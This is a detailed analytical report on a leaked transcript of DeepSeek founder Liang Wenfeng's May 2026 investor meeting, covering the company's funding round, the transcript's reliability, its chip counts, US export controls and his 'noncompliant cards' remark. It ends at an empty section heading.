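# Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to DeepSeek investors on Nvidia chips and China's AI gap

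## DeepSeek, its first outside funding and the May 2026 investor meeting

On 20 May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek, spoke privately online for almost four hours to investors who were about to become its first outside shareholders. A transcript began spreading across the Chinese internet on 22 July. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek still relied on chips from the American company Nvidia, and that Chinese AI trailed American AI mainly for lack of computing power. DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed the transcript. The remarks were notable coming from DeepSeek, which in early 2025 had persuaded much of the world that China could compete in AI despite US restrictions on chip sales. Within days of the leak, the company suspended a second funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, according to people who spoke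 to Bloomberg (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The round resumed in August and closed in October.

### Liang, High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and made his money by building High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. It ranked among the top four Chinese funds of its kind and was last valued at 8 billion dollars, according to the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024. In May 2023 High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate organization to build large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at the level of human ability, 于 (2023) reported at the time in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. The new company had no outside money, but it could use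 High-Flyer's 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a stock that only the big Chinese technology companies could match.

DeepSeek first put pressure on its rivals in May 2024, when it offered its V2 model at one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response.

DeepSeek became famous abroad eight months later, after it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. S&P's Chinese ratings company, 标普信评, wrote in *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* (2025) that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and verbal reasoning, cost much less to train, and reached 100 million users within seven days. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on the Monday after the release (Fortune, 2025). Investors questioned whether the hundreds of billions of dollars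 of planned spending on AI was necessary if a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply.

Outsiders have long disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek has, and its low training costs did not mean it had few. ChinaTalk's introduction cited a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to upwards of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, while the company acknowledged having 10,000 older A100s. When the interviewer asked Liang in 2024 whether he planned to raise funds, he said he had no short-term plans to do so. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and he identified the ban on shipping advanced chips as the problem.

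### The first round

Chinese reporters condensed this attitude into a rule. 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news desk, gives it as "no financing, no listing, no commercialization" in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, its edited selection of the leaked remarks. The last part was never literally true, since DeepSeek charged developers for access to its models and, according to the 2024 interviewer, made a profit. But it took no outside money for three years, and many investors had stopped asking to invest.

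Liang changed his mind because employees were leaving, according to *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), published by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model, released in late April 2026, lists nearly 300 authors, ten of them marked with an asterisk as having left. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of the company's first language model, went to Tencent. Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, left in March and reportedly joined ByteDance. DeepSeek's staff held share options, but without outside investors the options had no market price, and rivals were offering cash. A funding round would set a price. DeepSeek also planned to build and run its own data centers, which would have strained High-Flyer's resources. In May, Liang reportedly told the investors that keeping the team together was the only interest on which the company could not compromise, and that the new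 money had already removed much of the risk.

The round began in April, the parties signed at the end of May, and it closed on 16 June. 虎嗅网 list the following contributions, all approximate:

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent (internet company, owner of WeChat) | 10 |
| CATL (battery maker) and affiliates | 5 |
| NetEase (games) | 3 |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 |
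| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 |
| Loyal Valley Capital (investment firm) | 1.5 |
| Shixiang (investment firm) | 1.5 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (state) | 1 |

That comes to 51 billion yuan, or about $7.5 billion. Liang was by far the largest contributor. Tencent, which had hired one of the company's best-known researchers that spring, became DeepSeek's largest outside backer.

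Liang gave up very little control in exchange. All but one of the outside investors had to buy into a limited partnership that he manages and that holds the DeepSeek shares. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years, although TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) reports that they get some privileged financial information and priority in later rounds. The exception is the state's AI fund, which owns its 0.28% directly, has a vote and is exempt from the lock-up. Liang's combined direct and indirect stake stayed above 75%. His team also insisted on checking who was behind each participating fund. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Financing Story*, published by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, traced the money to about 100 institutions and individuals, and heard that Liang's firmest condition for all of them was that they not poach his staff or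 encourage them to start their own companies.

Sources disagree about DeepSeek's valuation in the round. Some of the confusion is between pre-money valuations, which exclude the new cash, and post-money valuations, which include it. 腾讯科技 gives a pre-money valuation of 367.5 billion yuan (54.3 billion dollars), which 虎嗅网 explains as 350 billion for the company plus 17.5 billion for a new pool of employee options. The other common figure, which appears in *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) from the news site 界面新闻 (Jiemian), is a post-money valuation of just over 50 billion dollars, or about 338 billion yuan. The two figures cannot both be right, because DeepSeek should not be worth less after taking in 51 billion yuan than it was before.

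DeepSeek has never published the terms, but the best public evidence is closer to the lower figure. In July Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker with a small indirect holding, told the stock exchange that a fund in which its subsidiary had invested paid 2.90 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Baptista (2026), reporting for Reuters, calculated that this values the company at 350.88 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats that as the post-money valuation, which is normally what you get by dividing a price by the share it buys. The company register also implies a value of about 350 billion, because Liang's partnership took in about 30 billion yuan from outsiders and held 8.52% of DeepSeek in July. 虎嗅网 may therefore have mislabelled a post-money figure when it called 350 billion pre-money. That is a guess, and it assumes that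 the register already counted any shares issued for Liang's own 20 billion. One source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that the post-money figure was about 400 billion.

On any of these figures the price had risen very fast. TMTPost put it at around 10 billion dollars when talks opened in April.

### The meeting

Several accounts of the investor meeting appeared in June, a month before the transcript spread. According to Liu, it took place in mid-May on Tencent's video-conferencing service, with two seats for each institution. Liang had mostly settled who would invest by then, so the meeting was more an introduction than a sales pitch. Most of the investors had never met him. He spoke first and then took questions. One corporate investor reportedly took ten minutes to introduce himself and ask three questions, while others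 whispered about who he was. Liang answered the first two, forgot the third, and asked him to repeat it.

The exact date, 20 May, comes from later coverage, including OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) fits that date, reporting on 22 May that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialization. The deal still looked unsettled from outside, as the same notice named Alibaba and the state's semiconductor fund as lead investors, and neither ended up in the round.

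*梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) is the fullest source on the meeting's length and structure. Its two reporters, from the newspaper National Business Daily, obtained the transcript of 34,000 Chinese characters in July. They report that the meeting lasted 3 hours 44 minutes, with Liang talking for two and a half hours, followed by about an hour of questions.

Restraint was Liang's theme in both Liu's account and the transcript, and much of the talk did not concern chips. According to Liu, Liang said that if AGI comes to account for 20% of GDP, a company that wants 5% for itself will lose to one that wants 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%. He reportedly described the path to AGI as a series of steps, with models that reason in writing in 2025 and agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in 2026. After those would come models that keep learning on the job as a new employee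 does, then models that develop their own successors, and only then capable robots. He also told the investors, who were about to put 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, that discussing a path to commercialization at any point in the previous three years would have been a waste of time.

The remarks that later drew attention were about what DeepSeek would need to climb that staircase. Liang made many of them when investors asked about the computing gap with the United States and about Chinese chips.

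### Chips, models and export controls

AI companies need chips to train language models, run them, and research better ones. In training, a company feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means computing a new answer every time somebody asks for one. Each answer takes little computation, but the requests never stop. Research needs chips because most ideas for a better model fail, and nobody can tell which ones without trying them. The industry calls the chips and chip time available for all this work "compute".

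People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Many large models, including DeepSeek's, process each token with only a small part of the network. The parameters used for a given token are called activated parameters, and their number is a better guide to running cost than the total. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 40 billion per token does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 40-billion-parameter model, though it still needs enough memory to hold the full trillion. Liang compares the largest Chinese and American models by their activated parameters.

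Chinese engineers call a single AI processor a card. Nvidia makes the cards that most AI developers prefer. Its H-series, on sale since 2022, includes the powerful H100 and weaker models, such as the H20, that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US rules. Liang reportedly counts DeepSeek's compute in H-series cards without specifying the model, although an H20 does only a fraction of the arithmetic of an H100. The GB200 and GB300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell, and combine AI processors with a general-purpose one. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, which includes the Ascend 950, the 2026 AI chip that the transcript calls "Huawei 950".

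Nvidia's position also rests on software. Developers have been writing for CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, since 2007, so the standard tools of AI research work on Nvidia hardware almost by default. To move a program to an Ascend chip, engineers have to rewrite parts of it and then tune it until it runs fast enough to justify the work. Chinese companies call this an ecosystem problem. Liang reportedly said that a company would buy Chinese cards and then be unable to use them.

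Since October 2022, US export controls have required a licence to supply the most advanced AI chips to China, and the government has changed the rules several times. The controls set limits on chip performance, so Nvidia has designed slower models for Chinese customers. They also cover the equipment and software for manufacturing advanced chips, which limits Huawei's production of good chips as well as Nvidia's sales.

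## How the transcript leaked and how far it can be trusted

Almost everything the public knows about Liang's view of these chips comes from a PDF whose author has never come forward. Software transcribed the meeting's audio into Chinese, an AI program tidied the text, and somebody passed the file on. Newsrooms then each edited it differently. As a result, several remarks exist in more than one wording, and some are probably not what Liang said.

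### From a WeChat group to the newspapers

According to the version of the transcript on the investment site Gelonghui, the meeting's host told investors before the questions began that Liang had mentioned sensitive matters, and asked them not to share screen recordings or pass on figures such as the number of cards. The investors mostly complied for two months. Liu's June article contained anecdotes and maxims but no chip numbers, and neither did The Low Down's English retelling of 29 June, *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round*.

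The PDF began to circulate in WeChat groups on the evening of Wednesday 22 July. The newsletter writer Fred Gao published an English account the same day. OODA Loop reprinted its introduction, which says the record became public "today". The leak caused excitement partly because Liang hardly ever speaks in public. He had given two long interviews since founding DeepSeek, both to the same Chinese publication, according to kuber.studio's blog post *DeepSeek's Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*.

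Chinese newsrooms had the file by Thursday morning. The business site Huxiu posted *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) ("Record of Liang Wenfeng's talk, from a WeChat group (full text)") at 10:50. A financial news site posted the 118 numbered remarks from Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) at 11:09. iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the best lines, followed at 12:32. The state-owned financial outlet Yicai also covered the remarks that day, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Li (李) and Wen (温) published in the evening, after checking with investors.

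English readers got several more versions. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, called parts of the transcript sensitive and translated only selected questions and answers, none of which included chip counts. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter about China, posted a bilingual text based on yet another Chinese edition, a machine transcription that people and AI had edited. Anthropic's Claude translated that edition into English, and Sinocism then edited the result.

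Some WeChat links to the text reportedly went dead, but nobody has established who removed them. A general ban by Tencent, which owns WeChat, seems unlikely, since its own news desk published the remarks the next morning. The leaker is also unknown. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, written in August, suggests it was someone in the audience who did not fully trust Liang's plan. This is a guess, and an investor could also have sent the file to a colleague for unrelated reasons.

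### Evidence that the meeting took place

Liang almost certainly met his investors in May. Bloomberg had reported his message to prospective backers by 22 May, according to Creative Collaboration's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* (2026). In June, Liu described the four-hour meeting, and in July, institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 that it took place.

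Liang's frustration, as sources described it to Fan and Li, indirectly supports the transcript's authenticity. A fabrication might also have frustrated him, but the sources referred to the comments as his.

The transcript conflicts with Liu's article on one detail, the video service used for the meeting. Liu says it was Tencent's, but in the transcript the host directs Liang to the chat window of a Zoom meeting. The host may have used "Zoom" loosely for any video call, or Liu's informants may have misremembered. That would be an odd mistake for a forger who had read Liu's article.

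### How closely the text follows what Liang said

Huxiu printed a warning above its text that names, numbers and wording may be wrong. The file gives the date as 20 May, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Huxiu had no recording to check it against. The file also does not separate the speakers.

Speech recognition is especially unreliable for a talk like this. Mandarin has many words that sound alike, so the software chooses characters partly by how likely each word is in context. It has most trouble with product names, figures, and English terms in Chinese sentences, because context helps least there. AI editing can then turn broken sentences into fluent ones, so readers can no longer see where the transcription was uncertain.

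The missing speaker labels also make it easy to mistake an investor's words for Liang's. At one point an investor tells Liang that, as he had said, the United States can train a model with 800 billion activated parameters but can hardly afford to run it for customers. Elsewhere in the transcript, Liang says something like this about China, not the United States. Gelonghui added labels, which helps, but someone had to work out who was speaking. Its text also begins with "Welcome, investors", a greeting apparently added by an editor, while Huxiu's begins in the middle of a sentence.

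The published versions differ by one syllable in a passage where Liang explains that restraint means giving something up now for a larger gain later. In the Huxiu and 腾讯科技 texts, he adds that "not open-sourcing" works the same way, which is the opposite of what DeepSeek does. Gelonghui prints "open-sourcing", which is surely what he meant, though the editor may have relied on common sense rather than a recording.

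Shortly before this, Liang tells a story about a model that DeepSeek first priced high because it feared too much demand. When it later cut the price to a quarter of that, employees cheered in the company chat. Huxiu calls the model "DDCP". iFeng Tech prints "DCP" and explains in brackets that this stands for decode context parallelism, a technique for spreading a model's work across chips, which DeepSeek would not have been selling to customers. Gelonghui avoids the problem by writing "one of our models".

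The name may have been V4-Pro. DeepSeek had released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April, as Creative Collaboration noted, and the same passage mentions a "V3.2 Flash", which looks like a mistake for V4-Flash. If the software or the AI editor got that version number wrong, others may be wrong too, including the one in Liang's reported claim that DeepSeek trained V3 almost without Nvidia's software.

The names of Anthropic's models were garbled the most. In the Gelonghui text, an investor asks about building a coding agent to match the level of "Office" and "MIS", and Liang answers that "Office" is a fairly certain target, while "MIS" is only a goal. These are most likely Opus and Mythos, two lines of Anthropic models, and another investor asks whether DeepSeek's next model will compare with "O4.7". The Low Down instead described "MILES/MIS" as DeepSeek's own training framework. With the names corrected,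 the exchange is one of the more informative in the transcript, because Liang says which American model he expects to match and which he is unsure about.

Some changes were deliberate. In Huxiu's text, Liang says that Zhipu, a rival Chinese AI company, also releases open models but seems to have been forced into it. Gelonghui replaces Zhipu's name with asterisks here but prints it elsewhere. 李 and 温 omit the part about force, and in their versions Liang says only that the two companies' approaches are "not entirely" the same. Where Huxiu prints "forced" (迫), iFeng Tech prints "chased" (追). The two characters look alike but sound quite different, so this error probably arose when somebody copied the page, not when the software transcribed Liang's speech.

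The passages on computing power contain errors, but most are easy to repair. In Gelonghui's text, Liang says DeepSeek cannot afford to "call" the largest models. iFeng Tech has "train", as do 李 and 温, who put the character in quotation marks, apparently to show they had corrected it. Gelonghui also has him say that an Nvidia card means "ten months' social cost" (*shehui chengben*). He almost certainly said that it recovers its cost in ten months (*shouhui chengben*), a phrase he uses throughout the talk.

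In all three texts, Liang also discusses what it would take to train a model "the same size as AI", where a company's name is evidently missing and nobody has restored it. The shared mistake suggests that the texts come from the same file, so a figure that appears in all three still has only one source.

The transcript's substance is better supported than its wording. According to 李 and 温, the investing institutions vouched for the content as well as the meeting. The reporters do not name these institutions or explain how they checked. An investor could probably confirm Liang's general argument two months later, but not every number.

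Liu's quotations help check the transcript because they appeared five weeks before the PDF. Liu quotes Liang as saying that his team had no fame and were just very ordinary people. The transcript has nearly the same words, along with the argument about shares of GDP. It also includes the long-winded corporate investor, who thanks Liang, compares DeepSeek's open models to a banyan tree full of birds, and asks about partners, hardware and data. Liang loses track of one of the questions, as he does in Liu's account.

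The transcript is much more likely to be an edited record of a real meeting than a forgery. None of Liu's quotations is about chips, and a forger could in principle have started from the article. But the forger would have had to invent some 34,000 characters of text, including a lost video connection and a five-minute break, and DeepSeek's own shareholders would have had to vouch for the result.

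A recording would settle most of the remaining doubts. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, reports working from an English transcription of the audio, checked against the Chinese text, and The Low Down's disclaimer also mentions a recording. Neither claims to have listened to one. The stated length of 3 hours 44 minutes could have come from the time marks in the PDF rather than from the audio.

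DeepSeek did not respond to 李 and 温, or to Bloomberg, which had not verified the posts when Fan and Li wrote about them. It is not known to have confirmed or denied the text since. DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly over these reports and could have called them fake, so its silence counts slightly in favor of the transcript.

### Whether Liang's figures are true

Even a perfect transcript would only establish what Liang said, and he could be wrong. He reportedly told the investors that DeepSeek had started two years earlier, but it had started three years earlier. The error is harmless and may be the software's. Readers can catch it because the date is public, but they can't check most of his other numbers this way.

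Outsiders can check Liang's pricing rule. He said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of new equipment in ten months, and that this means roughly a sixfold profit. The arithmetic works if a machine lasts five years, which is how long he would keep an Nvidia card on the books. Over those 60 months, the machine would bring in six times its purchase price, before electricity and other running costs.

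Beliūnas points out that this agrees with a figure DeepSeek published in early 2025, a theoretical profit of 545% on the cost of running its models, or revenue of about six and a half times cost. DeepSeek calculated R1's income at $562,027 on an average day, according to ChinaTalk. So Liang's account of his prices is plausible, but anyone who had read the 2025 figures could have written it, and it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek has.

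Inventing a stock of chips would have been risky for Liang, because his listeners were about to invest billions of yuan in DeepSeek and would later see some of its finances. The host's plea not to repeat the chip numbers also suggests that the organizers took them seriously. But Liang was raising money largely to buy more chips, so a shortage helped his case. He also spoke in round numbers and, apparently, mostly without notes.

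### The rest of the talk

Chips were one subject among many, and the selection of 118 remarks by 腾讯科技 gets to computing power only at remark 53. Liang keeps returning to restraint. He expects DeepSeek's strongest models to stay open because he sees no benefit in closing them and thinks outsiders who run them cannot match his costs. He would not cut prices further, since everyone can already afford them and lower ones would bring little extra use. The research problem he cares about most is continual learning. He says an AI asked to fetch a colleague called Xiao Wang needs to be told who Xiao Wang is, where to look and what to watch out for, which an employee knows after two months. He does not think a model should be called next-generation until it can learn such things by itself. In the meantime, DeepSeek will leave video generation and 3D to others. Its staff have no performance targets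 and should spend no more than half their time on assigned projects, although half of the core researchers are busy labelling training data. He also thinks China has too many companies building large models and that three or four would be enough. ChinaTalk observes that the possible dangers of AGI never come up in the four hours.

ChinaTalk also found that the investors asked more questions about Chinese chips than about any other topic. Hardware was therefore important to the audience, though the headlines may have exaggerated how much of the talk was about it.

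### Which remarks have the most support

The published versions go back to a common text, so the number of outlets that carry a remark is a poor test of whether Liang said it. Better tests are how often he makes the same point during the meeting and whether his numbers agree with each other. He makes his central claim, that a shortage of computing power explains most of the gap with the United States, in both his talk and his answers. He also mentions the 16,000 cards that Huawei had offered DeepSeek in both, and the second time he adds that this number can probably be made public. He says that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, and several of his other figures use the same ratio, which they would not if one of the numbers had been misheard.

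Other remarks, including DeepSeek's total of about 20,000 H-equivalent cards and the length of the American lead, each depend on a single passage. In the passage on the American lead, Liang gives several incompatible ranges within a few sentences. The texts from 腾讯科技, iFeng Tech and Gelonghui all contain this inconsistency. Liang may have been thinking aloud, or the AI may have joined fragments that did not belong together.

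The remark about noncompliant cards is one sentence in one answer. Gelonghui prints it and ChinaTalk quotes it. iFeng Tech omits it but quotes the next sentence, about why DeepSeek buys from Huawei. Within days, OECD's *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, made the much stronger claim that the remarks revealed the "illegal acquisition of US AI chips" and confirmed American allegations. In the transcript, Liang names no chip or law, and he says that DeepSeek can buy such cards but doesn't say that it has.

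## What Liang said about depending on Nvidia chips

A company can depend on Nvidia for the chips it already owns, the chips it can buy next, and the software its engineers write in. Liang reportedly told the investors that nearly all of DeepSeek's next machines would come from Nvidia. He described only the software dependence as almost over.

Liang said DeepSeek had trained V3, the model it released in December 2024, on Nvidia's cards but with hardly any of Nvidia's software, and that it could now do the same on Huawei's cards. The chairman of the US House Select Committee on China described a closer relationship in January 2026, saying that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with V3, which brought "major training efficiency gains". DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes hand-written instructions in PTX, a low-level language that Nvidia designed for its chips. Writing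 in PTX avoids parts of CUDA, but the programs still run only on Nvidia hardware.

### The 20,000 cards

Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. iFeng Tech also quotes him on the timing. He added that many machines had perhaps not arrived yet, and it is unclear whether the 20,000 includes them. He said DeepSeek had owned rather little compute in 2025 and was now expanding very aggressively. He described the large batches due over the next few months as "basically all Nvidia".

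The unit is imprecise because Nvidia's H-series cards vary widely. The table shows Nvidia's published specifications multiplied by 20,000. The arithmetic speeds are for BF16, a 16-bit number format that developers commonly use in training. A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a million teraflops.

| If "H" means | Arithmetic per card (teraflops) | Arithmetic of 20,000 cards (exaflops) | Memory speed per card (terabytes a second) | Link speed between cards (gigabytes a second) |
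|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 19.8 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 19.8 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 900 |

If Liang meant the H20, DeepSeek had only the computing power of 3,000 H100s. If he meant the H100 or the H800, the computing power is the same either way, but the H800 is worse for training, in which thousands of cards constantly exchange results. Nvidia cut its links to less than half the H100's speed to comply with the 2022 rules. The H20 is better at running a finished model than its computing power suggests, because a card generating text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, which the H20 does about a fifth faster than the H100.

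Liang was probably counting in H100s or H800s rather than H20s. High-Flyer's old stock of 10,000 A100s provides 3.1 exaflops, slightly more than 20,000 H20s. DeepSeek also reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which add another 2 exaflops. If Liang meant H20s, DeepSeek had less compute after its recent purchases than it and High-Flyer had together two years earlier. That is possible if the A100s stayed with High-Flyer or had worn out.

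The word "equivalent" also suggests that the fleet was a mixture, so DeepSeek may not have owned 20,000 physical cards. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell card, does about 2.3 times the arithmetic of an H100, so 20,000 H100-equivalents could be about 8,800 B200s or about 134,000 H20s. English-language coverage tended to omit the distinction between equivalents and physical cards. Beliūnas advertised a "20,000-GPU fleet", while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* gave the unit as the H100, which Liang is not recorded as naming.

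### Earlier estimates of the fleet

Liang's total is smaller than the 50,000 Hopper chips that Dylan Patel had attributed to DeepSeek, but the gap narrows when both are measured in the same unit. In January 2025 Patel's research firm, SemiAnalysis, divided its estimate into about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The H20s match the arithmetic speed of only about 4,500 H100s, so the estimate comes to roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents.

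That is close to 20,000, but the dates do not match. If most of Liang's 20,000 arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 until then, more than a year after SemiAnalysis published its estimate. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, went further than SemiAnalysis in January 2025, saying he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, at least five times as many as Liang's account allows.

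SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, which needed some of them for trading and other work. Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's own. He may also have understated the total, since he was asking for money to buy more. His number is still more credible than Wang's, because he was in a position to know and Wang gave no source.

### Turning money into cards

According to the remarks that Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) selected, DeepSeek's policy was to buy as many cards as it could get at a reasonable price. Liang said it would be ideal to spend all the new money within six months, but he did not expect to do so. He said cards were scarce and expensive, and that the purchasing department would have done extremely well if DeepSeek spent 20 billion yuan in 2026.

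He explained this by comparing Nvidia cards to a bank account. Cash in the bank earned perhaps 2% a year, he said, while a card recovered its cost in ten months. He was therefore willing to pay somewhat above the normal price and saw no need to keep a large cash reserve, since the cards would bring in money.

Liang's difficulty was finding a seller, since 20 billion yuan, or about 2.9 billion dollars, would be enough to greatly expand DeepSeek's fleet of 20,000 H-equivalents. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, for around 27,000 dollars. At that price, the money would buy about 109,000 chips. Even if half of it went on servers, networking and buildings, DeepSeek could still add more than 50,000 chips, over two and a half times its existing fleet.

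Liang was less clear about how much of this hardware DeepSeek needed to serve customers. Early in the talk, he said that sales to businesses could reach several hundred million dollars a year if demand kept growing and DeepSeek could buy more cards. Later he said that demand, not compute, would limit those sales, at least with current technology. If so, the new cards would be mainly for training and research.

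Liang did not want to design his own chips to end the dependence on Nvidia. He said a company that runs power stations doesn't have to make generators as long as somebody sells them at a reasonable price. DeepSeek had built all its own clusters (groups of linked machines) and intended to build larger ones using other companies' processors.

He also told the investors that Nvidia's cards could not be bought, which was forcing everyone in China to adopt Chinese ones. He can hardly have meant this literally if DeepSeek was expecting large deliveries from Nvidia. Perhaps a company could find thousands of cards at a premium but not the hundreds of thousands that the biggest buyers wanted.

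This makes it unclear where the new machines came from. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's outlook for the quarter that ended in April 2026 excluded all revenue from data-center processors in China. Many of DeepSeek's cards would have been in transit during that quarter. The exclusion makes a large, ordinary sale by Nvidia to DeepSeek less likely, although an outlook is only a forecast and resellers may have had older stock.

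### The "noncompliant cards" remark

One sentence in the transcript seems to offer an explanation. It came in answer to a written question about how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up by then. Liang began with Huawei. The 16,000 Ascend 950 cards it was giving DeepSeek were, he said, about a tenth of what the big internet companies would get. Huawei could spare no more, and the cards were not cheap. The internet companies wanted more and needed them more. He continued:

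"For us, we can buy some noncompliant cards" (*women keyi mai yixie bu hegui de ka*).

Liang said DeepSeek's purpose in buying from Huawei was therefore to help it build up its software ecosystem. He said the 16,000 cards were equivalent to only 4,000 of Nvidia's "B series", which was not very significant.

ChinaTalk takes this to mean that the internet companies need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek has another source. That is a sensible interpretation, but the Chinese has the two statements side by side, with no "because" between them. The remark was an aside in an answer about Huawei, and no investor is recorded as asking what he meant.

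The sentence is vague on almost every legally important point. Liang named no chip, seller or country, and "some" could mean a few dozen or several thousand. *Keyi* can express an ability, an option or a permission. Chinese verbs have no tense, so he could have meant that DeepSeek was already doing this or that it could if necessary. *Hegui* means "in accordance with the rules", and Chinese companies use it for rules ranging from foreign sanctions to their own purchasing procedures. A card without a proper invoice or import papers could be *bu hegui*, or not in accordance with the rules.

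### What the rules allowed in May 2026

Whether an Nvidia chip was legal in China depended on the model and when it arrived. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021, before the United States restricted them. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and in October the Commerce Department issued general rules on advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800. The department restricted that chip too in October 2023, and Nvidia followed it with the H20. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

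The Trump administration then loosened the policy. Since January 2026, the department had considered case by case any applications for chips up to the level of the H200. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on how many chips Nvidia could sell to China relative to its American sales. Blackwell chips were still above the limit.

| Nvidia chip | When a seller could send it to China without a licence | US policy in May 2026 |
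|---|---|---|
| A100 | until August 2022 | case-by-case review |
| H800 | until October 2023 | case-by-case review |
| H20 | until April 2025 | case-by-case review |
| H200 | never | case-by-case review |
| B200, GB200, GB300 | never | refusal in nearly all cases |

Chinese companies could therefore buy fairly powerful chips under license when Liang spoke, and the licensing was not very strict. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared empty and whose owners had links to a fund already on the department's blacklist.

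The Commerce Department issued further guidance on the controls on 31 May 2026, eleven days after the meeting, so Liang cannot have been referring to it when he called the cards noncompliant. The guidance could affect the machines he expected to receive later in the year.

Beijing had its own objections to Nvidia, so approval from either Washington or Beijing did not guarantee approval from the other. When Washington let the company resume sales of the H20 in 2025, the Chinese government ordered a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. That autumn the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers were cracking down on imports of Nvidia's AI chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases of the H200 by several companies, including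 DeepSeek.

### What Liang may have meant

The remark makes most sense if Liang was talking about chips that the United States would not allow DeepSeek to buy. He was contrasting DeepSeek with companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have much more to lose from American penalties because they have foreign shareholders and large businesses abroad. A moment later, he also compared Huawei's cards with Nvidia's B series. In another answer, he said any number of B200s would be worth buying at the time, then mentioned Tencent and Alibaba and said he believed the chips could not be obtained. That passage is badly garbled, but it suggests he thought the internet companies could not easily get Blackwell cards.

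That evidence is only circumstantial, because anyone discussing Huawei's newest chip in 2026 would compare it with Blackwell, whether or not they could buy Blackwell.

He could instead have meant cards that Beijing discouraged. The internet companies deal with Chinese regulators constantly, so they would also be the first to obey an instruction to buy from Huawei. A small company might attract less attention. But DeepSeek was no longer obscure by 2026, and a state fund was investing in the round. It would have been odd for Liang to tell prospective shareholders so casually that he could ignore the government's wishes, especially as he presented DeepSeek's work with Huawei as a contribution to a national effort.

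A transcription error is also possible. "Noncompliant" and "compliant" differ in Chinese only by the syllable *bu*, and the selection published by 腾讯科技 almost certainly has a stray *bu* in its sentence on open-sourcing. Just before the remark, Liang is quoted as saying that the internet companies' "pursuits" (*zhuiqiu*) are greater, but he more likely said "demand" (*xuqiu*).

Removing the *bu* here, however, would remove Liang's reason why the internet companies needed Huawei more than DeepSeek did, since they could buy compliant cards too. Some of the sense would remain if *bu hegui* were instead a mistake for *bu he guige*, which has one more syllable and means "not up to specification". That phrase would describe inferior cards and raise no legal issue, but nothing else in the transcript points to such cards.

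American export controls are therefore the likeliest explanation, but the case rests on a plausible contrast with other companies and on one unconfirmed sentence.

### Earlier allegations about DeepSeek's chips

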